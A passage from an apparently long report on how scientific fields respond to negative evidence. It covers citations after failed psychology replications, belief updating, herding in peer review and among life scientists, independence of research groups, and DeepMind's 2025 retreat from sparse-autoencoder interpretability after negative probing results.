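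Researchers responded modestly to the failed replication of facial feedback. Yearly citations of the original 1988 paper fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, while citations of other papers from the same journal and year kept rising. Favourable citations of the 1988 paper fell from 88% to 78% of the total, and unfavourable ones rose from zero to 7%. Researchers hardly responded to the failed replication of ego depletion. Citations of the 1998 paper went from 191 to 199 a year, and 77% of them were favourable after the replication, compared with 79% before.

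Most articles citing either paper did not mention its replication. For ego depletion, 20% of citing articles mentioned it in 2017 and 18% in 2019. For facial feedback, the share rose from 13% to 41%. A little-cited 2014 paper on ego depletion was the exception. The 23 laboratories had used its computer-based task, and more than 88% of the articles citing the paper also cited the replication, probably because its few readers were specialists who knew about the dispute.

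Sixty articles cited both an original study and its replication and still treated the original favourably; 31 argued for doing so and 29 gave no argument. Across all the articles that defended an original finding, the usual argument was that the two experiments differed in some way that mattered. A researcher who reads a replication and rejects it for a stated reason has responded to evidence, whether or not the reason is good. Most of the defences came from outside the original authors' circle. Of 45 articles containing counterarguments, three had an original author as a writer and nine had a past collaborator of an original paper's first author, although Hardwicke and colleagues warn that their method may have missed some ties.

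### How far citations fall on average

We can't estimate an average effect from four hand-picked cases. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) gathered 228 papers that had failed a replication and compared each paper's citations before and after the failure. They modelled how citations normally rise and fall over a paper's first 14 years to separate that pattern from any change after the failure appeared. They estimated that a failure lowered average yearly citations from 24.09 to 20.82, a decline of 14%.

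Citations also fell further with each year after the failure. This growing decline appeared in every model, whereas the immediate drop disappeared in one of the alternative models. The change was therefore more gradual than sudden, as one would expect in research.

Uncritical citations have probably fallen by more than 14%, because some of the remaining citations mention the failure. Clark and colleagues quote earlier estimates that 3% to 12% of citations after a failure are critical. That would make 18.3 to 20.2 of the 20.82 citations uncritical, a fall of 16% to 24% if none would have been critical without the failure.

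Two other teams compared citations after failed and successful replications. Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, followed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. A failed replication lowered citations of the original article by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication attempt.

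Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had been cited about 16 more times a year than those that succeeded. After the replications were published, the gap narrowed by only about one citation a year, which could be due to chance. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Within psychology that share did not rise steadily. It was 10% in 2016, 8% in 2017, 21% in 2018 and 7% in 2019.

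The 12% and von Hippel's 3% measure different things. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy counted any mention of a failed replication, including failures reported elsewhere, and their psychology sample was skewed towards the most cited papers. Von Hippel counted only citations of a single report covering a hundred experiments.

The result for economics is even weaker. In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) searched 112,000 papers for ones whose citation histories nearly matched those of 204 replicated papers. Suppose a replicated paper received 2, 5 and 8 citations in three successive years. A paper with 2, 6 and 7 is a closer match than one with 1, 4 and 10, although all three total 15, because its yearly differences add up to 2 instead of 4. Coupé and Reed then measured how far each replicated paper's citations rose above or fell below those of its matches, and compared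 papers whose replications had failed with those whose replications had succeeded or given mixed results. They found no evidence that failed replications reduced citations after three or five years.

Citations can fall steeply after a retraction, when a journal formally withdraws a paper. Coupé and Reed cite two estimates that retracted biomedical papers lose 65% and 69% of their yearly citations. A retraction notice usually appears on the paper's own page, whereas a reader has to search for a replication.

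### Why the estimates differ

Each team had to estimate how many citations the papers would have received without the failed replications, and each used a different proxy.

| Study | Failed papers compared with | Estimated effect | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Their own earlier citations | 14% fall, growing with time | Other changes in psychology during the same years |
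| von Hippel | Papers that replicated | 5–9% fall, not significant | Any citations that successes gain from being replicated |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | Papers that replicated | No significant change | Different trends before the replication |
| Coupé and Reed | Close matches, then papers with successful or mixed replications | No penalty found | Few close matches for highly cited papers |

The typical paper in Clark and colleagues' data appeared in 2007 and failed to replicate in 2017. Between those years, psychologists became warier of small samples and flexible statistics. A wary author might have stopped citing a 2007 experiment with 40 participants without hearing that anyone had repeated it. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that criticism of past research norms may have caused part of the decline in citations. Such criticism would be a common shock, as this report uses the term, and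 its effect is hard to subtract because the sample contains no unaffected papers.

Comparing papers that failed to replicate with papers that succeeded removes any shock that affects both equally, but it requires the two groups' citations to have been following parallel trends. In a follow-up, *Do Replications Make a Difference?*, Coupé and Reed (2023) argue that they were not, and that studies assuming they were gave biased answers. Their own method drops this assumption. In their preferred estimates, economics papers that failed to replicate received more citations than the others. With looser matching they received slightly fewer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

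Close matching tends to exclude famous papers, because few other papers are similar enough to compare them with. The median paper in Coupé and Reed's full set had 23 citations before its replication, but under their strictest matching rule the median fell to 6. A paper with six citations has few to lose, so we can learn little from their result about findings as prominent as ego depletion.

The publicity from a failed replication may also hide some of the damage to the original paper. By the median estimates, replicated economics papers received between half a citation and two citations a year more than their unreplicated matches. Coupé and Reed suggest that a replication may make more people aware of the original, although they also suspect that replicators pick papers that were already about to attract more interest. If publicity does add citations, a failure could lower readers' opinion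 of a paper without changing its citation count.

Sample size explains some of the disagreement. Clark and colleagues calculate that a study like theirs needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate to have an 80% chance of detecting the average drop in citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40, and von Hippel's 98 articles included papers that replicated. Their null results are compatible with a real decline of about 10%. Length of follow-up also matters if the decline grows slowly, but it can't explain why Coupé and Reed found no decline after five years. Overall, the evidence fits a small, slow loss of citations in psychology but doesn't demonstrate a loss in economics.

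A larger study is under way at the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a research community that maintains a library of replication attempts. *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) describes an analysis that draws on more than 1,000 replications across several fields and uses matched papers as controls. The team scheduled a presentation of preliminary results for May 2026. The project's web page, FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, lists only the study's registered plan, with no published estimate. *Did you know this study was replicated?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler) describes the library as neither comprehensive nor representative, since researchers do not choose at random which studies to repeat.

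### What psychologists believe

Citations are a poor measure of belief, as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data show even for the period before any replication took place. Experts had bet on which findings would replicate, and their bets predicted the outcomes well. Yet the papers they expected to fail had more citations than the ones they expected to succeed.

Measuring directly whether researchers change their minds requires asking them what they think before and after they see the evidence. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) did this with 1,096 psychologists. Each read summaries of up to three published experiments that other teams were about to replicate. For each experiment, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (*d* above 0.1). Between a year and eighteen months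 later, the same psychologists read the replication results and answered again.

McDiarmid compared their answers with those of an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The calculation treats a psychologist's first opinion as a bell curve with mean *m*₀ and standard deviation *s*₀, and the replication as another with mean *r* and standard error *s*. The ideal new estimate is an average of the two means, in which the more precise source gets more weight:

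m₁ = (m₀/s₀² + r/s²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s²).

In McDiarmid's example, a psychologist expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.145. The replication finds 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. This result is about eight times as precise as the psychologist's initial estimate (in the formula, 1/s² is 400 and 1/s₀² is about 48), so the new estimate is 0.07. The new curve is also narrower, and an ideal Bayesian's confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 would fall from 85% to 27%.

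Real psychologists moved in the right direction but stopped short:

| | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | Ideal Bayesian | Share of the ideal change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence called for less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% | about 60% |
| Evidence called for more confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% | about 40% |

Doubts about the replications explain only part of the shortfall. The benchmark assumes that the psychologists trusted the results completely, so the shortfall might be reasonable if they didn't. But even among answers from people who rated the replication as high in quality and very similar to the original, confidence fell only to 17%, when it should have fallen to 4%.

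McDiarmid also asked some of the psychologists in advance how various possible results would change their minds, a question nobody asks a research field before it shifts. These psychologists followed the evidence at least as far as they had said they would. They ended about 3 points less confident than they had predicted when the evidence was unfavourable, and about 11 points more confident than predicted when it was favourable.

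Personal attachment to a finding had little influence. Psychologists who wanted a finding to be supported lowered their confidence more than others did, partly because they had started out more confident. Among people who started at the same level, those who were more attached ended up slightly more confident, by about 2 points for each step on a five-point scale of attachment.

These changes of mind are large compared with the small changes in citations. One reason may be that McDiarmid showed people the results, while an author writing an introduction has to find them. As Hardwicke and colleagues point out, people may also answer a survey differently from how they act when their own work and reputation are involved. Some changes of belief also don't show up in citation counts, because other people can keep citing a paper after its author has privately stopped believing it. *Putting the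 Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) examined researchers' loss of confidence in their own published findings.

### Inertia

After the failed replication, most authors who cited the 1998 ego-depletion paper gave no sign of having considered the new result. They may not have been following anyone either. Updating and herding both explain why researchers change their views, but researchers may also show *inertia*, which means carrying on as before without weighing the new evidence or looking to what others have chosen.

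Citation counts don't distinguish inertia from other reasons for citing a study after a failed replication. One author may have read the replication and judged it flawed, which is a response to evidence. Another may keep citing the original because everyone nearby does, which is herding. Herding can persist despite better evidence, as it did among the laboratory students who stuck with the crowd against a better clue. A third author may never have heard of the replication.

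An experiment could test whether researchers cite a study because they don't know about its replications. *FLoRA-Notify* (Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to email randomly chosen researchers whose preprints (papers posted before journal review) cite studies with known replications. Researchers linked by co-authorship are assigned together, which should limit how much the comparison group hears about the replications. The team will then check whether each preprint has added a replication or dropped the original study. If the emails change many preprints, ignorance was part of the reason researchers cited the original studies alone. If researchers read the emails and change nothing, publicizing replications better will not be enough to change what they cite.

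Because inertia is common, finding no decline after a negative result is only weak evidence that researchers ignore evidence. Psychologists lower their confidence by 35 points when shown a failed replication, yet citations in their discipline barely respond to one. Suppose, again for illustration, that a visible decline follows a negative result in 30% of fields whose members respond to evidence and 20% of fields whose members follow one another. An observer who starts at even odds and sees no decline should multiply the odds that the field responds to evidence by 70/80, which lowers the probability from 50% to only 47%.

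A decline is also ambiguous. Clark and colleagues' 14% could mean that one author in seven read the failed replication and dropped the reference, or that a few influential reviews left it out and other authors copied their reference lists. Boredom could contribute too. According to *Psychology, replication & beyond*, psychologists rarely abandon a hypothesis because of one decisive negative finding and mostly just lose interest in it.

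Researchers may also keep citing a finding after they stop working on it. A psychologist who stopped running ego-depletion experiments in 2016 might still cite the 1998 paper in an introduction three years later. These citation studies show that authors seldom stop citing a failed result, but not how many stop building on it. Counts of new experiments, grants and doctoral projects would be better evidence of who left, but the studies did not collect them.

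In psychology, failed replications with dozens of laboratories and thousands of participants changed citations slowly, if at all. So if most of a field drops a method within a year or two of a single negative result, the strength of that result is probably not the only reason. Researchers may also have heard the news unusually fast, had a rival method ready, seen a leader drop the method first, or lost their funding.

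## Life scientists, reviewers and leaders: measuring who follows whom

When a psychologist stops using a method soon after a famous colleague does, she may have followed the colleague, or both may have read the same failed replication. The dates alone can't show which (this is the reflection problem again). Researchers can learn more from cases where something unrelated to the evidence removes the leader or decides who leads, such as when a leading scientist dies in mid-career or conference organisers choose at random who speaks first.

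### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They listed 12,935 elite scientists, chosen for their grants, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

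The team defined each star's field using the "related articles" feature of PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The feature matches papers by subject keywords and by the words in titles and abstracts. If the team had used citations or co-authorship, the field's boundaries would have depended on the relationships they wanted to study. Each paper on which the star was last author (the place life scientists give to the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death defined one subfield. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist who died in 2003, was last author on 12 papers in that period. One of them, on how budding yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields, most of them very narrow.

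For controls, the team looked for papers from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations and whose last author was a living star of similar age. This gave 31,142 control subfields. In the year of the death, subfields whose star had died contained an average of 76 articles and control subfields 77, although the team had not matched on that number.

They then estimated

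E[yᵢₜ] = exp(β₀ + β₁Aᵢₜ + β₂AᵢₜDᵢ + f(ageᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ),

where yᵢₜ is the number of papers in subfield *i* in year *t*, leaving out the star's own. Aᵢₜ equals 1 after the death, and each control takes the date of the death it is matched to. Dᵢ equals 1 if the subfield lost its star. The last three terms allow for the subfield's age, the calendar year and the subfield's usual level. The effect of the death is β₂, and an estimate of 0.082 means a rise of e^0.082 − 1, or 8.6%.

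| Authors | Change in papers | Change in grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +5.2% (could be chance) | +4.7% (could be chance) |
| The star's past co-authors | −20.7% | −23.3% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% | +11.6% |

The two sets of subfields followed similar trends before the death and gradually diverged afterwards. Within five years, extra papers by people who had never worked with the star made up for those her co-authors no longer wrote.

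Output in both sets of subfields peaked about two years before the death and then declined. The 8.6% means that papers by non-collaborators declined more slowly where a star had died, not that researchers rushed into the field. Non-collaborators wrote only about 3.3 papers a year in an average subfield, so the effect is roughly one extra paper every three or four years, or two a year across all of an average star's subfields.

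Those extra papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. Non-collaborators published 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% for citations and 26% more in the next 4%, but there was no clear rise in the bottom three-quarters. Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on literature from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from within the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited some of it did not rise.

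### What had kept outsiders away

Only three of the 452 stars sat on NIH grant panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals, so few could have used such positions to keep rivals out. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. In subfields whose star had more citations than the median star, non-collaborators' papers rose by 13% after the star's death, compared with 4% in the others, which could be chance.

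The star's co-authors may also have kept others out of the field. After the deaths of the more eminent stars, papers by non-collaborators rose by 14% where few of the star's co-authors had sat on NIH panels, and did not rise where more had. They also rose more in loosely focused subfields (22%) than in tightly focused ones (7%). Many of these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on individually, and they show only correlations because stars were not randomly assigned well-placed co-authors.

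These results may mean that the stars had suppressed dissent. On this reading, people with different ideas stayed away while the star was alive, and their ideas turned out to be good, at least as measured by other scientists' citations. In the 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars "tend to hold on to their exalted position a bit too long", but in the published version they called the implications for social welfare ambiguous. There are good reasons for this caution. If stars had been silencing dissenters, their rivals inside the subfield should have published more after the star died, and they didn't. The newcomers' papers also added to the earlier work without overturning it.

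Lost expertise explains why co-authors published less in the field after the star's death better than deference does. If they had merely been deferring to her, her death would have freed them to do other work in the field. A drop is what we would expect if they had lost a source of ideas, money and equipment. But lost expertise cannot easily explain why scientists who had not worked with her published more.

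Ordinary competition could explain that. Under the priority rule, an outsider gains little by competing with a star on her own subject and more once she has died. Consistent with this, the newcomers did not publish more in total but moved effort from other subfields. Competition explains less well why the largest increases came in subfields where the star's work had been losing momentum before she died. Such a star should have been easier to compete with, yet outsiders waited until she died, which suggests that her reputation deterred them more than her current work did.

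The deaths do show that researchers' choice of subject depends partly on who else is working on it, whatever the evidence. If people with different ideas tend to work elsewhere while a leader is active, agreement among those who remain is weaker evidence than it looks, even if nobody has hidden an opinion. The size of this effect will vary between fields, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics.

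### Who speaks first

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, could choose who would lead. They worked with the organisers of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, where reviewers independently score each paper from 1 to 6, then read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and discuss the paper online.

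The team picked 1,544 borderline papers on which reviewers disagreed. For 755, chosen at random, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the other 789 they asked the least favourable. They then asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join, so that the same mix of people would take part either way. The reviewers did not know about the experiment until it was over.

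Many did as the organisers asked. The most favourable reviewer opened the discussion for 53% of the papers in one group and 9% in the other. The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the group with more favourable openers and 25% in the other, whereas the opposite pattern would be expected if reviewers follow the first speaker. The difference could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher. The requests changed who opened the discussion for about 44% of papers, so even a true difference of 1 point, the top of that interval, would mean an effect of roughly 2 points on those papers. A large effect in the expected direction is therefore unlikely.

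The reviewers converged all the same. The standard deviation of their scores fell by about a fifth in both groups, and someone who saw only the scores before and after might have called this herding. Here is why that would be a mistake, using three invented reviewers:

| | Before | Everyone moves a fifth of the way to the average | Everyone moves a fifth of the way to the opener |
|---|---|---|---|
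| Critic | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Undecided reviewer | 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Enthusiast, who opens | 6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Average | 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

The gap shrinks by the same amount in both cases. An observer can tell whether people followed the opener only by comparing the average with what it would have been under a different opener. In the trial, the average rose by 0.01 points in both groups. The reviewers may have given some weight to everyone's opinion, or the authors' reply may have corrected both the critic and the enthusiast.

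Convergence is also poor evidence that people have found the right answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of hospital care. After talking, reviewers agreed more with their partners but no more with reviewers in other pairs. If discussion had led everyone towards the truth, agreement across pairs should have risen too.

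The trial is weaker evidence about leaders. The reviewers didn't see each other's names, so they could not defer to a famous colleague, and they had already committed to their opinions in writing. People who lead a research field have also usually put themselves forward, and Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment in which first speakers influenced a group much more when they had volunteered than when the experimenter had picked them at random.

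### When reviewers can see names

In *A randomized controlled trial on anonymizing reviewers to each other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned papers and reviewers at the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence to discussions in which reviewers either could or could not see who the others were. For each paper with both senior reviewers (professors and other professional researchers) and junior reviewers (students and postdoctoral researchers), they checked whose original score had been closest to the final decision. There were 242 such papers in each condition.

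With names visible, a senior reviewer had been closest for 50% of papers and a junior for 25%. With names hidden, a senior had been closest for 40% and a junior for 29%. The rest were ties. The person who made the decision could see the names in both conditions, so the difference probably came from the reviewers. Senior reviewers posted less often when their names were visible, so they did not get their way by talking more. The evidence is modest (*p* = 0.04, in a study that made several comparisons). It also doesn't show that deferring was a mistake, because senior reviewers may know more.

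Rastogi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which reviewers saw invented scores from fictitious reviewers. The real reviewers changed their scores 47% of the time. The invented scores contained no information about the work, so any reviewer who changed a score because of them was responding to opinion alone. Together, the three experiments suggest that reviewers respond to other people's opinions, and somewhat more to those of senior people, but there is no sign that they give extra weight to whoever speaks first.

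### Claims from overlapping teams

Dependence would be harmless if connected groups were right as often as separate ones. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared the two using 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity. They checked the claims against LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots had measured the effects of thousands of compounds on human cells. They counted a claim as replicated if its data showed a change in the same direction.

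This is a noisy test. Overall, 56% of claims matched, and about 50% would have matched by chance. The share that matched rose to 60% for claims where the robots' results were consistent across cell types, doses and durations. To study communities, Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims that met this condition and had support from more than one paper. They measured the overlap between two papers with the *Jaccard coefficient*, which is the number of items the papers share divided by the total number of different items in the two. If two papers have five authors each and three in common, there are seven different authors and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. A claim's independence score is 1 minus the average overlap between its papers. The team also measured centralisation, which is high when a few authors wrote most of the papers on a claim.

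| Feature of the papers behind a claim | Odds ratio for replication, from the lowest value in the data to the highest | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Independence of methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Independence of prior work cited | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

An odds ratio of 0.36 means that if a claim from the least centralised community has a 75% chance of replicating (odds of 3 to 1), a claim from the most centralised community has a 52% chance (odds of 1.08 to 1). Danchev and colleagues estimate that a claim supported by many papers, all from a centralised community, is about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

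The communities that replicated less also agreed more. Two papers on the same claim reported the same direction of effect 98.9% of the time if they shared an author and 88.9% of the time otherwise.

These are associations, so overlap may not be what makes claims unreliable. When the journal's reviewers objected to causal wording, Danchev and colleagues agreed and changed it. Reliable claims may instead attract independent groups. A drug effect that appears under many conditions is easier for an outside laboratory to find, and a laboratory that looks for it and fails may never publish. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied in the robots' data, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if it is correct, support from separate groups is a sign that a claim will hold up.

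### Counting independent groups

These results suggest a way to estimate how many independent groups stand behind a field's opinion. Suppose *n* groups each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size σ, and any two groups have on average a share *s* of their error variance in common. The variance of the groups' average is then

(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)s].

For *N* fully independent groups it would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of groups:

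N = n / [1 + (n − 1)s].

*N* ranges from 1, when the groups share everything, to *n*, when they share nothing. As more groups join, *N* approaches 1/s, so at an average overlap of 0.2, even a thousand groups count as no more than five.

Overlap in authors, methods and prior work can stand in for *s*, but shared authors need stricter treatment than the Jaccard coefficient gives them. In Danchev and colleagues' data, papers without a common author disagreed 11.1% of the time, and papers with one disagreed 1.1% of the time. Suppose that a fraction *c* of the pairs with a common author merely repeat one result, while the rest disagree as often as strangers do. Then (1 − c) × 11.1% = 1.1%, so *c* is about 0.9. Any shared author makes two papers behave almost like one. (Some of that agreement may come from using the same cells or doses, which is also a form of dependence.)

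A practical rule follows:

1. Merge groups that share any author on the question at issue.
2. For each remaining pair, calculate the overlap in methods and in prior work cited, leaving out items that almost everyone in the field uses.
3. Take the larger of the two overlaps. Adding them would count the same dependence twice, because groups that share methods tend to cite the same work.
4. Average over all pairs and put the result into the formula as *s*.

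Suppose four laboratories, run by Ann, Bob, Carol and Dora, have all rejected the blood test for kidney disease. Ann and Bob have written papers on it together, so they count as one. Carol shares half her methods but little of her reading with them, which gives an overlap of 0.5. Dora works differently and overlaps by 0.1 with each of the others. The average overlap is 0.23, so *N* is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.23), or about 2, which means the four rejections count as about two independent ones.

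The rule assumes that groups whose methods overlap by 0.5 share half their error. Nobody has established this, so reporting a range is sensible. Halving the overlaps in this example gives 2.4 groups, and doubling them gives 1.6. The count will also be too high if groups depend on one another in ways their papers don't record. For example, Dora may have trained with Ann or dropped the test on her advice.

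Even slight overlap matters when there are many groups. When 30 independent checks of the blood test split 20 to 10 against it, the odds against the test were 1,024 to 1. With an average overlap of only 0.07, the 30 laboratories would provide about as much evidence as 10 independent ones, the surplus of 10 unfavourable results would count as about 3.3, and the odds would fall to roughly 10 to 1.

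## Sparse autoencoders: an alignment method that met published negative results

Psychologists barely changed what they cited after failed replications with thousands of participants, whereas a leading AI alignment team changed its priorities faster and on weaker evidence. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cut back their work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had occupied them for much of the previous year, after a handful of negative results that they considered weak individually. SAEs are a method in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain how a neural network produces its answers by examining its internal calculations.

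### What sparse autoencoders promised

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer. Much of the calculation happens in *neurons*, units that each produce a single number. Researchers can read these numbers, but for years they could rarely say what any one neuron was for. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron serves several unrelated concepts.

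An SAE is a second network that is meant to undo this mixing. It takes a list of activations x and computes

f = σ(Wx + b),  x̂ = Vf + c.

The list f is much longer than x, often with 16,000 to a million entries, and σ sets most of them to zero. x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the few entries that remain. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f).

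The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers hoped that each entry, or *feature*, would then stand for one concept a person could name, such as a bridge or an attempt to deceive.

Two papers in 2023 made this look possible. Many later papers introduced better training methods, benchmarks and large public collections of ready-made SAEs. The most ambitious hope was "enumerative safety", a complete and accurate inventory of what goes on inside a model, which someone could search for dangers.

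### Doubts before March 2025

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so nobody could check whether an SAE had found the right features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, May 2024) pointed out this gap and proposed comparing SAE features, on specific tasks, with features learned from labelled examples. Nanda led DeepMind's interpretability team. Most papers continued to score SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a given number of features, which is easy to measure but doesn't show that the features are useful.

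*EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) was blunter. Before Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its next SAE paper, Casper listed ten things it might contain and gave each a probability. The paper contained the three Casper considered most likely, mostly demonstrations on hand-picked examples, but none of the other seven, although the probabilities implied that about one of those would appear. Casper concluded that Anthropic had not yet shown that SAEs were more useful than *baselines*, the simpler methods engineers already have, but did not think the research was misguided.

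By October 2024 Nanda had turned this challenge into a public question on Metaculus, a forecasting site, about whether SAEs or a similar method would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. Forecasters put the chance at 63%, which Casper thought was too low. The question came close to stating in advance which result would matter, something research fields rarely do. Nanda then assessed the evidence for SAEs and their biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), an invited workshop talk. Anyone who looked to Nanda for guidance could therefore have picked up the doubts months before DeepMind published a negative result.

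### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already make some easier task possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations.

A standard tool for this is a *linear probe*, which gives each request the score w·x + b and learns the weights w from labelled examples. A *dense* probe uses every number in x, while a *sparse* SAE probe uses only a few entries of the SAE's list f. The team predicted that sparse probes would do better on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier with only a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

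They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 *out-of-distribution* examples, which came from different collections and disguised requests in different ways. Some harmful requests came with a *jailbreak*, wording meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful-looking text. A harmless training example might ask the model to count the words in a dangerous request, while a harmless test example might ask it to put such a request in capitals. The model was Google's Gemma 2 9B, whose internals anyone can inspect.

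The team scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. A probe that used the single best SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A sparse probe with about 20 features could, and it also handled new examples of the same kind. The team had predicted that sparse probes would do better than the dense probe out of distribution, but this one did distinctly worse.

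The SAEs had learned from general text, so they may have missed concepts that matter in conversations. The team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Another check showed that the SAEs were losing information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the original x, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test examples but by 0.048 out of distribution.

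The SAEs did help in one way. One of the best features for separating the two kinds of request responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only its harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and other giveaways before running the main test. This probably helped the dense probe too, since it might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why the sparse probes lost. The SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts. Or "harmful intent", as the data's labellers understood it, may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would lose. One reader argued in the comments that a probe trained on human labels will find the human concept, while an SAE is supposed to find the model's, so a fairer test would be to predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This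 is a good defence of SAEs as a scientific instrument, but not as a practical tool for spotting harmful requests, which is what the team had set out to test.

### The reasons for cutting back

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind called the result of their own experiment disheartening but not enough to make them change direction. They said no single negative result would be enough, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. They gave more weight to the shortage of successes, reasoning that if SAEs were a big advance, it should not have been so hard to find a task where SAEs beat the baselines. The few clear wins came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for patterns in text.

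The team therefore made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. They added that SAEs were not useless and that not everyone else should stop working on them. SAEs still seemed good for exploring puzzling behaviour, and it was hard to tell which of their faults could be fixed. A recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, had already reduced some of them. The team could imagine returning to this research if someone made significant progress on the core problems or if they found a promising direction themselves.

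### Four negative results, two groups

Smith and colleagues cited three parallel results. The most thorough came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), in which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, picked the best on held-back data and recorded its score on fresh examples. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the set. The difference between the two scores is what an engineer would gain by having SAEs available.

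With plenty of data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, so they made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the number of examples, made one answer rare, corrupted the labels and changed the kind of text. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions.

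Apparent successes kept disappearing when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the baselines. Anthropic researchers had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse when the probes used the whole prompt instead of a single position. When the team tested probes that used the whole prompt, the share of comparisons won by SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the baseline could use the whole prompt too.

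The other two results concerned changing a model's behaviour. Farrell and colleagues had found in 2024 that SAEs were less effective than baselines at making a model forget knowledge useful for bioweapons. Wu and colleagues found that SAEs also did worse at *steering*, which means pushing a model's output towards a chosen concept. On their benchmark, AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better.

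| Result | Task | Tie to DeepMind's team |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Detecting harmful requests | – |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 113 classification tasks | Rajamanoharan and Nanda are co-authors, and Nanda was the mentor |
| Farrell and colleagues | Removing dangerous knowledge | Arthur Conmy, a member of the team, is a co-author |
| Wu and colleagues | Steering | No shared author |

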